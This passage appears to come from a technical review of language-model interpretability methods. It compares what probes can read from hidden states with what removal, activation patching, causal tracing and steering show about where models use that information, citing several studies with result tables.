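The probes recovered each property about equally well whether or not it varied in training. Much of the information came from word vectors trained beforehand on other text. When the word vectors started out random, accuracy on tense fell to about 63%, again with little difference between training with and without variation in tense.

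In an artificial task, the model had to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and half of the strings contained a "c" at a random position. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could detect it well above chance. The probe was less accurate when the model's hidden states had fewer dimensions, so models may be more likely to keep useless information when they have spare capacity.

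None of these models were transformers. Such leftover information is probably more common in transformers, because the residual stream keeps whatever no layer deletes. But most properties of language, including tense, are of some use to a language model that learns to predict all kinds of text. It is harder to determine at which layers the model uses them.

### Removing a property from the hidden states

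Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, remove a property from BERT-base's hidden states and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting words. They start by training a linear classifier to predict the property, such as part of speech. They then delete the directions that the classifier uses. For a single direction w of length 1, the new vector is

h′ = h − (w · h)w

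The classifier can no longer use h′ to predict the property, but a new one might find it in other directions. So they train another classifier on the new vectors, delete its directions as well, and repeat until a classifier does at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they run the rest of the model on the altered vectors.

Removing many directions could damage the model regardless of what they encode, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions as a control. The table shows the results at the last layer, just before the output step. BERT could see the words it had to predict, and its accuracy before any removal was 94%.

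| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed, of 768 | Word accuracy without the property (%) | Word accuracy without random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Parts of speech, 12 labels | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Parts of speech, 45 labels | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
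| Grammatical relations | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that is present but unused where the probe finds it. A probe identifies them with 83–85% accuracy, compared with about 59% for guessing the most common label, yet removing this information slightly improves word prediction. Parts of speech do matter, since removing them harms word prediction far more than removing random directions does.

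Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy did not correlate with the effect of removing a property. This is weaker evidence, because they tested only six properties and the number of directions removed varied so much between them. Removing grammatical relations took away almost the whole vector, so removing the same number of random directions would have done nearly all of the damage. Subtracting the damage done by random directions raises the rank correlation with probe accuracy from about zero to 0.58, although with so few properties even that could be chance.

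Another objection is that the deleted directions may also encode information correlated with the property, such as a word's position in the sentence. To check this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model as extra inputs and retrained its output step. For the 12 parts of speech, accuracy recovered to 97.3%, so the labels made up for the damage. For grammatical relations, it recovered only to 73.8%, so the removal had also destroyed other information.

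The method can also remove too little. It deletes only what a linear classifier can find, and later layers could still use nonlinear traces of the property. If removal has no effect, the model may not need the property, or it may have used those traces.

### Removing the property at different layers

Elazar and colleagues then removed properties at each layer in turn and let the remaining layers run. With the words visible, removing part-of-speech information did the most damage at layer 11, where word accuracy fell 41 points more than when they removed random directions. A probe could read parts of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer, so its scores did not show that layer 11 mattered most. Removing named-entity information also did the most damage at layer 11, with a loss of 31 points.

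The results were quite different when a mask hid the word that BERT had to predict, as in its original training. Parts of speech mattered most around layer 3 and at layer 12, although a probe could read them accurately only towards the last layers. Named entities mattered most at layer 4. Removing phrase boundaries did the most damage in layers 5 to 7, which suggests that BERT uses them in its middle layers and only passes them on through the later ones.

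Later layers can restore a property that was removed earlier, so these peaks do not simply show where the model uses it. With the words visible, removing part-of-speech information at one of the first seven layers lowered the scores of probes on later layers by only 6 to 13 points, compared with 17 to 46 points for removal in the second half. Part of the damage from removal at layer 11 may therefore occur because only one layer was left to repair it. With the word hidden, early removal was harder to recover from than late removal. After removal at layer 2, probes on later layers reached only 33–42% accuracy, not far above the 32% from always guessing the most common label.

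### Patching a hidden state

Activation patching replaces a hidden state instead of deleting part of it. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies the hidden state at one layer and token from the first run into the second, and lets the second run continue. If the answer changes to match the first prompt, the later layers must have used something in that hidden state. Because patching replaces the whole hidden state, the two prompts should differ only in the property of interest.

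Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, applied this to GPT-2, Gemma and DeepSeek models that they had fine-tuned on simple logic questions. For example, they copied the vectors of "Ben is purple" over those of "Dave is nice" and asked whether Ben is purple. Replacing the vectors of the whole first sentence worked well in early layers, but its success fell sharply with depth in all three models. By the later layers, attention had probably already moved the relevant information to the tokens that follow. A probe on the word "purple" could presumably still identify the colour in a late layer, even though the answer no longer depended on that vector.

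They also found that from layer 7 of GPT-2 onwards (counting from 0), the model still answered well when they set every token's vector to zero except those of the full stops and the question mark. The other tokens' vectors were therefore unnecessary at those layers, even if a probe could have read information from them. In Gemma, there was no layer at which the punctuation was both necessary and sufficient.

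Even a causal test of where information sits may not show where to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied causal tracing, a form of patching, and did not use probes. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the 28-layer model GPT-J assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.92. Random noise on the tokens of "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original vectors at one place and measures how much of the lost probability returns:

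tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_original − p_noisy)

Hase and colleagues compared this tracing effect with how well editing the weights at the same layer made the model give a different, false answer. Across 652 facts, the correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, the layer usually edited, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

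However, there was little variation in editing success for tracing results to explain. Editing was over 96% successful on average at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation between layers was the difference between the last layer and the rest. But the correlations between tracing results and editing success were also near zero for other editing methods. Editing can evidently overwrite a fact at many layers, including some where tracing finds little sign of it.

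### Steering a hidden state

Steering adds a vector to the hidden state at a chosen layer while the model runs:

h ← h + αv

where v is a direction that represents the property and α sets the strength. If v points from negative to positive film reviews, for example, the model should write more positively. A useful control is a random direction of the same length. If steering works and the control does not, the later layers respond to that direction. This is not quite the same as showing that they rely on it when nobody is steering.

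A failure to steer is even harder to interpret, because v may be the wrong direction. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that the best direction for reading a property is usually not the best one for changing it, so the probe's weights are usually not the best choice for v. A simple alternative is the mean difference, which is the average vector of true statements minus the average vector of false ones.

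For example, suppose one number in the hidden state is a truth signal plus some noise, and a second number is the same noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, which cancels the noise. But true and false statements differ on average only in the first number, so pushing the hidden state along the probe's direction also changes the second number, which is unrelated to truth.

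Sadeghi and Becker compared steering directions in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, at strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on neutral text by the same amount. For truthfulness, the best probe's direction had 21–64% of the mean difference's effect. In Gemma, the mean difference steered better even though it was almost useless as a probe (AUROC 0.60). For sentiment, the best probe's direction steered about as well as the mean difference.

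If steering with a probe's weights does nothing, the model may still be using the information. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) reports that steering along a probe's direction had no effect on behaviour at any strength, while patching the hidden states had a clear effect at particular layers. Later layers can also undo the effect of steering. In *Stories in Space* (2026), the effect of steering at a single layer, chosen because probes did well there, faded within a few layers and did not change the model's behaviour. Steering a range of layers had an effect that lasted until the output.

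Li and Subramani could read a word's inflection from every layer with probes, and they also tried to change it by steering. In most models, steering worked almost perfectly at every layer. In the Qwen2.5 models, its average effect fell from about 1.0 to between 0.6 and 0.7 at around 10% of the depth, although inflection remained easy to read. They connect this drop with strong compression in the middle layers, where a single direction accounts for at least 90% of the variance in Qwen2.5 1.5B's hidden states.

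That explanation is doubtful, since GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B have equally compressed middle layers and Li and Subramani report no such dip in either model. Li and Subramani also measured the effect on a classifier's predictions, not on the text the model wrote, a limitation they acknowledge. Their experiment therefore shows that a property a probe can read can be harder to shift at some layers, but it does not test whether the model uses that property.

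### The best layer to probe and the best layer to steer

Sadeghi and Becker also measured probing and steering at ten depths in each model. The table shows some results for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, numbered here from 0. The probe scores are AUROCs. The steering rows show how far the mean difference shifted the model towards true answers or positive words, on two different logarithmic scales.

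| Layer | 4 | 10 | 14 | 18 | 24 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, probe | 0.886 | 0.946 | 0.960 | 0.952 | 0.939 | 0.937 |
| Truthfulness, steering | −0.016 | 0.455 | 0.333 | 0.117 | 0.041 | 0.011 |
| Sentiment, probe | 0.915 | 0.971 | 0.980 | 0.974 | 0.963 | 0.964 |
| Sentiment, steering | 0.071 | 0.300 | 0.849 | 1.065 | 0.974 | 1.135 |

At layer 28, a probe can still distinguish true from false answers about as well as at layer 10, but steering has lost nearly all of its effect. Sadeghi and Becker set a separate limit on side effects for each layer, so the steering strength varied, but this doesn't explain the loss, because the limit was looser at layer 28 than at layer 4. Sentiment behaves differently, possibly because steering at a late layer can directly raise the scores of positive words, whereas no particular word makes an answer true.

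*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for emotions in three models that accept text, sound and images. The next table lists the best layers from both studies, again numbered from 0.

| Model | Layers | Property | Best layer to probe | Best layer to steer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | Truthfulness | 14 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | Truthfulness | 16 | 14 |
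| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | Truthfulness | 24 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | Sentiment | 14 | 28 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | Sentiment | 18 | 28 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | Sentiment | 21 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 28 | Emotion | 27 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | Emotion | 25 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 36 | Emotion | 10 | 19 |

The layer where the probe scores highest is never the layer where steering works best, but some of the gaps mean little. Steering Llama's sentiment works about as well at layer 16 as at layer 28, and in all three of Sadeghi and Becker's models, the probe scores hardly vary from three-eighths of the way through the layers onward.

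Wang and colleagues conclude that choosing a steering layer by probe accuracy is a mistake, and say that steering in the right layers is about 26 times as effective. That figure compares steering four middle layers together with steering the last layer alone. Steering layer 18 alone raised the measured probability of joy by 0.152, and steering layer 27 alone raised it by 0.021. This is a sevenfold difference, but the 95% interval for each effect includes zero. In a larger sweep of single layers, layer 18 was also the best for joy, so the direction of the difference is believable.

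Wang and colleagues also claim that the best layer for steering always lies about 50–75% of the way through the model. Three models are too few to support this well, and one of them, MiniCPM-o, showed no detectable response when steered towards joy at four layers, so its best steering layer may be due to chance. The correlations between probe accuracy and steering effect across layers ranged from 0.36 to 0.55, so probe accuracy was a poor guide to the best steering layer but still had some use.

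### When the two agree

For truthfulness, the best layers for probing and steering were only two to four layers apart. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) found one close match and one clear mismatch in speech models. For speakers' age in HuBERT, the best layer was 13 for probing and 12 for steering, and the rank correlation across layers was 0.64. For speakers' gender in Whisper, the best layer was 9 for probing and 23 for steering, and the correlation was zero. The paper concludes that probes can narrow the search for a layer to steer in some settings but offer no general rule.

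For probing and intervention to agree on a layer, the probe's score must also peak at one. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe scored 100% at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, while intervening had its largest effect at layer 5. A weaker probe, limited to the one direction that the researchers intervened on, pointed to the first 16 layers without singling out layer 5.

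The closest agreement between where an answer can be read and where steering works comes from the logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to each layer's hidden state. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) measured how often the top word at each layer of the 26-layer model Gemma 2 2B was the correct answer, using five kinds of one-word answers, such as the next day of the week. For four of the five, steering at the layer with the best logit-lens score had at least 99.7% of the largest effect at any layer. For geography, the best layer for steering was 22, but the logit-lens score was highest at layer 25, where steering did almost nothing.

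A trained linear probe was over 93% accurate at every layer, including early ones where steering had no effect. Billa argues that steering works when the added vector lines up with the output step, which the logit lens measures directly and an ordinary probe does not. Steering succeeded in four cases, all at layers 23 and 24, close to the output, so its agreement with the logit lens is little evidence of how earlier layers use the information. Two of the steering directions were also based on only three or four examples of the target word.

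The logit lens can miss a layer where steering works well. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) steered with function vectors, which represent a task, such as naming a country's capital, instead of a particular answer. In a Llama model, adding the vector for the capital task at layer 4 produced the right capital 88% of the time. With the logit lens, the answer was among the top ten words in at most 5.6% of cases at any layer. The vector at layer 4 seems to specify the task that later layers carry out, so the logit lens cannot read the answer there.
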